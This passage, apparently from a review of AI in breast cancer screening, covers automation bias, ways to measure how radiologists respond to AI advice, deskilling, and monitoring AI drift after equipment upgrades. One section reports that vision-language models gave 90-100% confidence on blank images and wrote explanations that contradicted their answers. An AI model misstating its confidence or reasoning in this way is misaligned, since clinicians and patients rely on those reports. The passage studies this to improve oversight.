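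The "rule-out" label carries the opposite risk, that readers will miss cancers. It reassures readers more than the absence of a mark does, and the Nottingham readers already missed many more cancers when the software had left them unmarked. Researchers could not detect this harm from overall sensitivity if few of the test cancers were in the rule-out zone, so they would need to report how often readers missed those cancers with and without the label.

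A programme with an AI second reader can avoid both labels by using the AI's uncertainty to decide who reads each mammogram. The first radiologist reads without seeing the AI's output, and a second person reads the cases on which the AI is uncertain. The readers don't need to know why they received a case. When a flag reaches arbitration, the panel could see the marked region, the local chance of cancer given the readers' and the AI's opinions, and a specific warning such as "implant" or "machine not in the training data". A specific warning lets the arbitrators judge whether the problem affects their own reading too.

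### When showing confidence did not help

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw an AI's answers, then its answers with probabilities, and later the tumour's location as well. The AI was right about 81% of the time.

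When the AI showed a top probability below 90%, clinicians trusted and agreed with it less than when it showed none. They also spent about 50% longer on each image, but their accuracy did not measurably improve. When the probability was 90% or more, their accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to overreliance.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The images with high and low probabilities were different, and everyone saw the answers without probabilities first, so difficulty, practice and fatigue could all have affected the results. It is also puzzling that the fall of 1.5 points was significant (p = 0.020) while a fall of 8.7 points with low probabilities was not (p = 0.675). The experiment provides stronger evidence that low probabilities make clinicians slow down than that high probabilities make them careless.

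*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a study in which five medical experts saw a model's blood cell classifications with uncertainty scores. It concludes that the scores alone were not enough to counter overconfidence in the model. Errors with low uncertainty are the hardest to counter, because the score makes them look reliable. As Pesapane told AuntMinnieEurope, a confident algorithm can make an error more persuasive.

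*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, by contrast, reports that four radiologists performed better with an algorithm's assistance on suspicious findings, which included its certainty. None of these experiments used an ordinary screening list or tested how arbitrators respond to a second reader's confidence.

### Confidence and reasons in words

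Vision-language models can give an answer, a confidence score and a written reason together, which seems to convey uncertainty more fully than a score alone. Nam and colleagues tested whether the three agree with one another and with the image. They asked four open models to assign mammograms a breast density or BI-RADS category, score every option from 0 to 100 and explain the choice in a sentence. They then repeated the questions with a blank image, an unrelated photograph or no image. Each question included the option "none of the above", which was correct whenever the mammogram was missing or replaced.

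The models' confidence in their answers mostly stayed between 90 and 100, whether or not they were given a mammogram. MedGemma never chose "none of the above" when a BI-RADS question came without a valid image. Qwen2-VL chose it for 92% of those questions, but also for 63% of the real mammograms, so that answer was not a reliable sign of a problem with the image. Shuffling the options and adding a few filler options changed between 40% and 99% of the answers.

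The written reasons usually matched the answers, but on BI-RADS questions the reason and the answer were both wrong in 56 to 92% of the cases with a readable explanation. A matching reason was therefore little evidence that the answer was right. In one case, InternVL3 correctly gave category 0, which calls for further imaging, but explained that the breast was normal. MedGemma also described the breast as normal and gave category 1, which fits that description but was wrong. A test that counted only correct categories would have scored InternVL3 higher, even though its reason contradicted its answer.

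These models were small and either general-purpose or broadly medical. On one dataset, always choosing the most common BI-RADS category would give 59.4% accuracy, and none of the models beat that. Larger models or ones trained specifically for mammography may do better, and the blank-image test is easy to repeat on them. If a model reports 95% confidence when given a blank image, a radiologist has no reason to trust the same figure when it is given a real mammogram.

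## Testing the radiologist and the AI as a pair

Most published accuracy figures, like a test with a blank image, measure the software on its own. A screening programme needs to know how many cancers its radiologists find when they work with the software. Five radiology societies note in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies raise doubts about whether a person and an AI reliably catch each other's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that researchers should measure clinicians' performance directly, with and without AI, because a model's accuracy does not show how well clinicians perform.

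### An accurate AI that did not help

A large experiment with chest X-rays shows how far the two can differ. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the truth.

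The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its probabilities with a radiologist's would have given an AUC of 0.88. With the AI's help, the radiologists' estimates were 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they were no closer to the specialists' opinion, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range.

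To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log odds with AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's result + *d* × log odds without AI

For an ideal reader, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being cancer, and the AI's result has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it only to 34%.

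The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as new, though much of it came from the image they had just examined. For example, if 10% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it, that result alone is a reason to raise the radiologist's estimate. But if the radiologist has seen a shadow that usually leads the AI to report 70%, a result of 30% is a reason to lower it. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that people who ignore this overlap can make worse decisions with an informative AI than without it.

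Automation bias can occur even when the average weight is low. When a radiologist is close to the threshold for recall, a confident wrong result from the AI can shift their judgment enough to change the decision, even at a weight of 0.26.

### Four rates that need an unaided opinion

Screening readers make a yes-or-no decision, so simpler measures are enough. These measures require the radiologist's unaided opinion on each mammogram, the AI's result and the radiologist's final opinion. The table gives invented results for a radiologist who reads 200 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

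| Unaided opinion | AI's result | Cancers | Final opinion right | Healthy women | Final opinion right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the unaided opinion and the AI agree, the final opinion does not reveal whether the radiologist relied on the AI, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain. The four rates therefore use only the disagreements:

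| Rate | Unaided opinion | AI's result | Radiologist | Cancers | Healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | Right | Wrong | Switches | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | Right | Wrong | Stays | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Right advice accepted | Wrong | Right | Switches | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Right advice refused | Wrong | Right | Stays | 6 of 15 (40%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |

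With the AI, this radiologist gains nine cancers and loses four, so sensitivity rises from 75% to 80%. As long as the radiologist keeps every opinion that the AI shares,

change in correct decisions = right advice accepted × cases only the AI got right − wrong advice accepted × cases only the radiologist got right

The AI's accuracy does not determine how often the radiologist accepts its right advice or its wrong advice. If the radiologist had accepted right advice on only three of the 15 cancers and wrong advice on five of the ten, the pair would have found two fewer cancers than the radiologist alone, even with the same AI.

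Researchers should report the rates separately for women with and without cancer. If the rates are pooled, this radiologist accepts wrong advice in 6 of 20 cases, and readers can't see that missing marks were misleading twice as often as false ones. Researchers should also count a mark in the wrong place as wrong advice, even if the woman has cancer.

Measuring over-reliance without the radiologist's unaided opinion greatly overstates it. The AI missed 20 of the cancers in the table, and the radiologist's final opinion was wrong on 14 of those 20, or 70%. But the radiologist would have missed ten of those 14 without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, ten of which define over-reliance in a way that includes such shared errors. Lay people took part in 20 of the 22 studies, so the measures have had little testing on specialists.

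Agarwal and colleagues used three designs to obtain radiologists' unaided opinions, because each design has a weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients with and without AI, which rules out memory of a case but provides no unaided opinion on the same patient to compare with the aided one. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it, so any effect of a second look can't be separated from the effect of the AI. The two-week gap in the second design seems to have prevented memory of earlier AI results from influencing later readings, because radiologists' estimates moved towards an AI result they could see but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

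Radiologists also change their minds without AI. If a radiologist rereads the ten cancers unaided and drops two, the AI caused only two of the four losses in the table. A study should therefore include some cases that radiologists read twice without AI.

### Ninety cancers in 100,000 screens

Large screening trials provide little evidence about automation bias because they include few cancers that the AI misses. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses 15% of cancers, 100,000 screens contain 600 cancers, and the AI misses 90 of them.

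If a trial split these women equally between reading with and without AI, each group would have 45 such cancers. If seeing the AI's output lowered radiologists' detection of these cancers from 71% to 39%, as in the Nottingham eye-tracking study, the AI group would lose about 14 of them. Chance often produces a difference of 20 between groups of this size. AI would also offset the loss if it helped radiologists find 6% more of the other 255 cancers. MASAI was about this big, so its good overall result is compatible with substantial automation bias.

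Researchers could study the 45 cancers directly by also running the AI on the control group's mammograms, as the MASAI team is doing. This comparison would be enough to detect a fall from 71% to 39%. But many cancers that an AI misses in ordinary screening are invisible to people too, so the starting rate would probably be lower and the fall smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, a trial would need about 385 AI-missed cancers in each group, which would require screening about 860,000 women.

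A reader study avoids this problem by collecting the rare cases. At the same rates, the records of 67,000 past screens contain 60 cancers that the AI missed. If 20 radiologists read each case with and without AI, they produce 1,200 pairs of readings. These are less informative than 1,200 separate cancers, because readers tend to struggle with the same images, but far more informative than a trial's 45.

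### The price of planted errors

Researchers can plant errors by choosing mammograms that the AI got wrong or by altering its output. The first method is more natural, but the AI's real errors tend to occur on difficult images. With altered output, researchers can show the same image with correct advice to some readers and wrong advice to others. This removes the difference in difficulty that makes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues harder to interpret.

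*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging experiment of this kind, using correct and incorrect versions of an AI's risk estimate. Trainee radiologists chose the correct next step in 84.0% of 150 assessments with correct advice and 67.3% of 150 with incorrect advice. The gap of 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 27) is much smaller than the 60 points in the Dratsch experiment, although the tasks were different. A drawback of altered output is that it can include mistakes no real AI would make, such as passing an obvious tumour, which radiologists may find easy to resist.

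Both methods fill the test with cancers and errors, and this changes how people read. The 758 mammograms in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half of them with cancer, came from a real screening service, so the original decisions are available for comparison:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reader study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
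| Reader study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Both measures differed more between the clinic and the test than between readings with and without the AI. The study attributes this to radiologists gradually realising how common cancer was in the test. Using different radiologists, who had no earlier mammograms for comparison, probably contributed too. Unaided readings in such a test are therefore not representative of ordinary screening.

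Researchers can correct the arithmetic but not the behaviour. Sossavi and colleagues gave each case a weight:

weight of a cancer = 0.006 / share of cancers in the test

weight of a healthy case = 0.994 / share of healthy cases in the test

If half the cases are cancers, weighting the results to a cancer rate of 0.6% means counting each cancer as 0.012 and each healthy case as 1.988. This gives a realistic cancer rate, which matters for PPV, but the results still come from radiologists who were expecting cancer.

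Radiologists' trust in the AI is harder to keep at its normal level during a test, because frequent errors may teach them to doubt it. A test with 60 planted errors needs about 860 mammograms to match the 7% error rate of the German screening unit's software. At 30 seconds each, reading them takes about seven hours with the AI and another seven without it.

### Four tests in order

No single study can answer all the questions, so a programme needs to run several in sequence. The early studies are cheap and put no patients at risk, and if one gives a bad result, the programme can avoid paying for the next.

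| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running on local mammograms | How often the AI flags, fails to read an image or misses a known cancer | How people respond to it |
| Crossover reader study with planted errors | The four rates, measured on the same images | Behaviour in ordinary screening |
| Study with real arbitration | How many of the AI's correct flags lead to a recall | Whether women benefit from those recalls |
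| Randomised trial with interval cancers | The net effect of the whole arrangement | Which part of it caused the effect |

In silent running, the AI scores the programme's own mammograms and no reader sees the results. About 3,500 women are enough to measure a flag rate of 10% to within one percentage point. Measuring a sensitivity of 85% to within five points takes about 200 cancers, or 33,000 women with complete follow-up, so a programme should check the flag rate on current mammograms and the sensitivity on older ones. If it has kept each reader's original opinion, it can also see how often the AI and the readers miss the same cancers. It still won't know how many of the women flagged only by the AI have a cancer that further tests would have found.

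In a crossover study, each radiologist reads every case twice, some first with AI and the others first without it. *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* describes one in which 12 radiologists read half the cases with AI and half without in each of two sessions four weeks apart. This design makes practice and memory affect readings with and without AI about equally, unlike in the Nottingham study.

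If the programme plans to hide the AI's output from the first reader, that reader will have no advice to accept or refuse. Researchers could instead test whether radiologists search less carefully when they know an AI will check the same cases. To do this, they could tell radiologists about the AI check for a random half of their lists.

Testing an AI second reader requires a study with real arbitration. Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators in London removed nearly all of the AI's extra detections, which no study of first readings could have predicted. The four rates can also be measured for arbitrators, if each records an opinion before seeing the AI's marks. If the study uses past cases, researchers already know which women developed cancer, but arbitrators may be less cautious than in real life.

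Only a trial in a working service can show what happens to patients, and its endpoints should include interval cancers. The trial should be randomised, because results are hard to interpret when radiologists choose whether to use the AI, as Eisemann and colleagues found in PRAIM. Adding a third group to a design like MASAI's would let researchers compare showing the AI's output with hiding it, though the trial would need many more women.

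### Separating the AI's accuracy from the reader's response

When a pair does badly, the programme needs to know whether to improve the software or the way people use it. To separate the two, Sossavi and colleagues estimated two effects of having an AI instead of a radiologist read first. The total effect is the whole change in the accuracy of the final decision. The controlled direct effect is the change when the AI's and the radiologist's first readings are both right or both wrong, so it reflects only how the second reader responds.

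An invented example shows how the two can point in opposite directions:

| First reader | First reading right | Final decision right after a right first reading | Final decision right after a wrong first reading | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 90% | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| AI, if the second reader responds as to a colleague | 80% | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| AI, with the second reader's actual response | 80% | 95% | 60% | 88% |

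The total effect is a loss of 1.5 percentage points. The AI's lower accuracy causes a loss of 5.5 points, and the second reader's closer checking recovers 4. The controlled direct effect is zero when the first reading is right and a gain of 20 points when it is wrong. In this example, the programme should improve the software, because the second reader already makes up for some of its weakness.

The real results had the same pattern. With an AI as first reader, the odds of a correct final decision were 0.75 times those with a radiologist as first reader (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). After adjustment for whether the first reading was correct, the ratio was 2.14 (1.45 to 3.15).

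There are two reasons to be cautious about the second figure. First, the model gives one ratio for all cases, but second readers were more likely to dismiss correct marks from the AI than from a radiologist, and they were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cancers. Across all first readers, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. Second, some of the AI's errors may have been easier to spot than the radiologists'.

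### Differences between readers

AI can help some radiologists and harm others, which an average doesn't show. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 of the participants across 15 findings. It measured error as the difference between the probability a radiologist gave and the one the specialists gave, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unaided, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. The AI's effect on a radiologist's error ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal, it ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

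Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and unaided skill did not significantly predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. The size of the AI's own error mattered more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists', but rose by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80.

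Yu and colleagues found no significant link between radiologists' unaided skill and the AI's effect when they measured skill on one set of patients and the effect on another. A link had appeared at first because of regression to the mean. Suppose a radiologist who normally finds 75% of cancers has bad luck and finds 65% in the unaided session. The result in the next session, with AI, will probably be closer to 75%, and the improvement will look like an effect of the AI. Radiologists who had good luck in the unaided session will seem to do worse with AI. Any claim that AI helps weaker readers and hinders stronger ones, such as the one Povyakalo and colleagues made about CAD, needs the same check.

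Other studies find that beginners are easier to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave an opinion on X-rays before and after seeing an AI's result. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. In the breast imaging experiment, wrong risk estimates also did more harm to early-stage trainees than to advanced ones. These findings may not conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, who studied practising radiologists with a median of six years' experience. Inexperience could matter much more during training than afterwards.

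Comparisons of junior and senior readers often show which group performed better with AI, rather than how much AI improved each group's performance. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* reports that junior clinicians with AI did worse than senior ones with AI, but the juniors might have improved just as much. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of three-dimensional mammography, AI brought no significant improvement for either group.

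Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to AI before deciding who should get AI support. That is difficult in screening. To estimate within ten percentage points how often one radiologist accepts wrong advice, a test would need about 90 cancers that this radiologist finds unaided and the AI misses. A programme can realistically estimate the rate for its readers as a group and identify only the most extreme individuals. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI, so adding a short test of self-assessment might help.

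### Differences between machines and populations

Results also depend on where researchers test the AI. In the pooled tomosynthesis studies, the AI's sensitivity differed between Europe and North America. Conti and colleagues describe a review that found too few independent tests across ethnic groups, levels of cancer risk and imaging techniques.

A test set may include too few mammograms from one make of machine to give a reliable estimate of the AI's accuracy on it. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a Japanese study, 233 of 338 mammograms came from GE machines and five from a Siemens machine. Even if the AI had read all five correctly, its error rate on that machine could plausibly have been as high as 45%.

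The mammography machine also affects how much harm automation bias does. In Blum and colleagues' Swiss data, the software missed 12 of 33 cancers on Philips machines and 2 of 62 on Siemens machines. If seeing the software's output lowered radiologists' sensitivity to the cancers it missed by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham, their overall sensitivity would fall by about 12 points on the Philips machines and one point on the Siemens machines. The same radiologists and AI could therefore pass a test in one screening unit and do serious harm in another.

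## Keeping radiologists' own skill and monitoring the AI in use

A radiologist and an AI that pass every test before launch can still do worse later. Experienced radiologists may lose some of their ability to read mammograms without the AI, and trainees who have always had it may never develop that ability. The AI's performance can shift when a screening unit changes its machines or software. A programme that checks its radiologists and the AI only against each other could miss a decline in both.

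### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the same 19 endoscopists did without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

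| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms (odds ratio 0.69).

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The results with AI on don't show which explanation is right, because a loss of skill and an influx of patients with fewer adenomas would each lower both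 later figures. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

If AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the endoscopists seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

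### What we know about mammography

No study appears to have measured how well radiologists read mammograms unaided before and after months of routine AI use. After a search of four databases in the summer of 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* bases its account of lost unaided skill on the Polish study alone. The automation bias experiments in mammography measured readers while the AI's output was on the screen, so they show that wrong output can mislead radiologists, but not whether using AI over time makes them worse at reading without it.

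The MASAI trial may have some of the missing data. Its 16 radiologists alternated between reading with AI and reading without it, much as the Polish endoscopists did. Double reading without AI found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 in the analysis of the first 80,033 women and 5.0 per 1,000 over the whole trial. The rate was therefore probably a little lower among the later women, but such a small difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing the control group with the same sites' results from before the trial would be a better test.

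Such a dip would also bias the trial's main result in the AI's favour. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if exposure to AI weakens doctors' unaided work, a trial's control group does worse than doctors did before that exposure, which makes the AI look more helpful than it is.

### The case that AI teaches

AI might also improve unaided reading, because it points out things a reader has overlooked. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The study counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

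| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced group's apparent gain disappeared once the analysis accounted for which endoscopist did each examination (odds ratio 1.03). For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss.

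Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. If so, the harm may fade once people stop using AI. But that would not help a screening programme that intends to keep using it. Whenever the software failed, the programme's radiologists would be working without AI between days of using it, as the Polish endoscopists were.

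The Norwegian beginners also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, so normal learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues. In that study, detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, and endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better when working independently, but the study included only six people, whose natural ability may have differed.

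Learning from an AI is harder in mammography than in endoscopy because feedback is slower. An endoscopist can inspect a marked spot at once, remove the growth and get a laboratory result, while a radiologist who dismisses a mark may wait three years to find out whether that was correct.

### Trainees who have always had AI

The evidence from trainee radiologists shows how they perform with AI but not what they learn from it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging initially recognised 72.0% of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, and 82.3% when they reassessed their answers with AI. Nobody tested them without AI afterwards, and the study compared their answers with the experts' opinion rather than with biopsy results.

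In his article on teaching residents, Pesapane proposes that trainees form an opinion before opening the AI's result. This gives them practice in searching a whole image and shows their teachers what they can do alone, whether or not it improves accuracy on the day. He also wants trainees to notice when they are reading faster, to state their disagreements with the AI aloud in meetings, and to write one line each time they overrule the AI or its result overrides theirs. He would judge any course on AI by whether it answers "how would I notice that this tool is failing".

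A trainee could answer that question only slowly from a personal log. At the German screening unit's rate of about one disagreement in ten, a trainee who read 5,000 mammograms a year would log about 500 disagreements, and perhaps nine of those would involve a woman with cancer. Departments should therefore pool the logs. They should also add the final diagnoses, including those made years later, because without them a trainee might assume the AI was right.

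For the same reason, trainees need a prepared collection of cases to learn from the AI's errors. If an AI misses 15% of cancers, a trainee reading 5,000 mammograms a year will see only four or five of its misses. In the London arbitration study, Warren and colleagues gave readers practice cases that showed the AI's decision, the true diagnosis and the location of any cancer. A department could use these as a simple model for training, but hide all three until the trainee has answered, and include many cancers that the AI missed.

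AI may also reduce readers' practice by taking over some of their readings. The readers in the London study read an average of 6,000 examinations a year. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing one of two readers with AI removed 46% of the readings done before arbitration. If every reader's workload fell by that much, each would see about 3,200 examinations a year and 19 cancers instead of 36, not counting arbitration. A programme could avoid this by having fewer people each read more examinations, but it would then train fewer new readers.

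### How an upgrade changes the AI's flags

An AI's performance can change even when the AI itself has not changed. A mammography machine turns the raw X-ray signal into a picture by adjusting contrast and sharpening edges, and replacing the machine or upgrading its software may change this processing. A radiologist may hardly notice the difference, but the AI learned from pictures with the old appearance and may score the new ones higher or lower.

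Small shifts in the AI's scores have large effects if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the scores of healthy women and of women with cancer follow bell curves of equal width, and the AI flags 5% of the healthy women and 80% of the cancers. If an upgrade raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AI flags 12.6% of healthy women. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the AI flags only 1.6% of healthy women, but it also flags only about 63% of cancers. People soon notice the extra work caused by an upward shift, whereas a downward shift reduces their work while the AI misses more cancers.

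This has already caused trouble in Britain. An equipment upgrade roughly tripled the recall rate of the AI that Ciurescu and colleagues describe, and Kelly and colleagues had to raise the London thresholds they had set using images from 2016.

More shifts of this kind are likely. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and reports a range of software versions, processing settings and X-ray doses, with versions changing over time. The audit used information stored with the images and did not test how any AI responded to these differences, but it shows that an AI's training images will probably be older than the equipment it works with.

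### Catching the change

A chart of the AI's flag rate is the quickest check, because it needs no diagnoses. If the AI normally flags a share *p* of women, then in a week with *n* women the rate should nearly always stay within

*p* ± 3 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

If the AI normally flags 6.5% of women and 500 are screened each week, the chart's limits are 3.2% and 9.8%. The 11 to 12% that the AI initially flagged in London would have crossed the upper limit within a week. A rise to 8% would usually take about two months to detect, even if the chart combined data across weeks.

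In practice, the AI's weekly recall rate varies by more than chance, because different groups of women attend. Kelly and colleagues found so much variation from week to week that they consider drift hard to detect. Plotting the human first readers' recall rate beside the AI's helps, since a change in which women attend should affect both. Each mammography machine also needs its own chart. If one of five machines starts to produce twice as many flags, the rate for the whole unit rises only from 6.5% to 7.8%.

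Physicists already check mammography machines with phantoms, plastic blocks containing details of known size and contrast. Imaging the same phantom before and after an upgrade can reveal a change in sharpness, contrast or dose before any woman is screened on the upgraded machine. But a simple phantom does not look like a breast, so the AI's score for it may mean little. If the unit has kept raw image data, it can process the same 1,000 past examinations with the old and new software and run the AI on both sets. Any difference in what the AI flags must come from the upgrade, because both sets come from the same examinations. The same test works for a new version of the AI.

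After a shift, the programme can recalibrate by choosing a threshold that restores the intended flag rate. This restores the workload but not necessarily the accuracy, as Blum and colleagues found with the Philips machines. To check accuracy, a unit needs cancer cases, which accumulate slowly. In a study reported in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) ran an AI silently alongside double reading in South Birmingham for eight months and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the readers. The readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses. With so few, a measured sensitivity of 85% would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

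### A monitoring scheme for readers and AI

No single check covers both the radiologists and the AI. The table shows how quickly five checks could work in a service that screens 20,000 women a year.

| Check | What it can reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag rate for each machine | A shift in the AI's scores | Days to weeks |
| Test set with known cancers, read without AI | Readers losing the ability to recognise cancers | At each yearly test |
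| Random share of women read without AI | Readers becoming less careful in daily work | Months for recall rates, far longer for cancers |
| Cancers that only the radiologist flagged | Readers missing the same cancers as the AI | About two years |
| Review of interval cancers | Cancers that the readers, the AI or the arbitrators missed | Up to three years after screening |

A test set measures how well readers can perform when they try, while the random share measures their unaided detection in daily work. If daily detection falls but test results hold steady, the problem is probably attention, and reminders or shorter sessions may help. If both fall, readers need retraining.

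Two people should read each mammogram in the random share without AI. They should know that no AI will check it, because expecting a check may make them less careful. But they may take extra care when they know the AI is off, so this method could underestimate the problem.

One service cannot measure detection this way because a random tenth of 20,000 women would include only about 12 cancers a year. Showing a fall in readers' sensitivity from 75% to 65% takes roughly 325 cancers before the change and as many after it. A national programme could find enough. Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, according to University of Cambridge figures reported in Zhang's (2026) Xinhua news agency article, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. A random 3% of them would include nearly 380 cancers. If AI had replaced the second reader, checking this sample would require about 63,000 extra readings a year, a small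 part of the number the AI saves.

Reviewing interval cancers is slow, but it shows who missed each cancer. In Kelly and colleagues' British data, 336 of 115,973 women had an interval cancer. At that rate, about 58 of the 20,000 women screened each year would have one. A 20% rise would be well within chance, so the count is a poor way to detect a problem. Looking up each woman's original readings is more useful, because they show whether the AI flagged the right spot, whether the radiologist did, and whether arbitrators dismissed it.

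### Why more agreement can be good or bad

Agreement between the radiologist and the AI is easy to track, but it can rise for opposite reasons. The table shows two invented outcomes for the 60 cancers in the earlier example, after some years of use.

| | Both flag | Only radiologist flags | Only AI flags | Neither flags | Agreement | Flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 40 | 5 | 13 | 2 | 70% | 58 |
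| Radiologist has learned from the AI | 46 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 58 |
| Radiologist has come to depend on the AI | 43 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 80% | 55 |

Agreement between the radiologist and the AI rises to 80% whether the radiologist has learned from the AI or come to depend on it. A radiologist who has learned from it finds 51 cancers when reading alone, up from 45. One who depends on it still finds 45, but more of them are cancers the AI also finds, so the pair misses three more than before. Counting the cancers that only the radiologist flags distinguishes the two cases. In a service screening 20,000 women a year, a drop like the one in the table would reduce this count from ten a year to four, and it would take about two years of data from before the drop and two from after to distinguish it from chance.

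Agreement between the AI and the radiologist can also rise when the radiologist's reading hasn't changed. In the earlier example of two operating points, moving the AI from the sensitive to the specific setting halves its false flags. That alone raises agreement on healthy women from about 87% to 91%, but the AI also misses more cancers. Programmes should therefore record every change of threshold and software version, and calculate agreement separately for women with and without cancer.

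### EDITH

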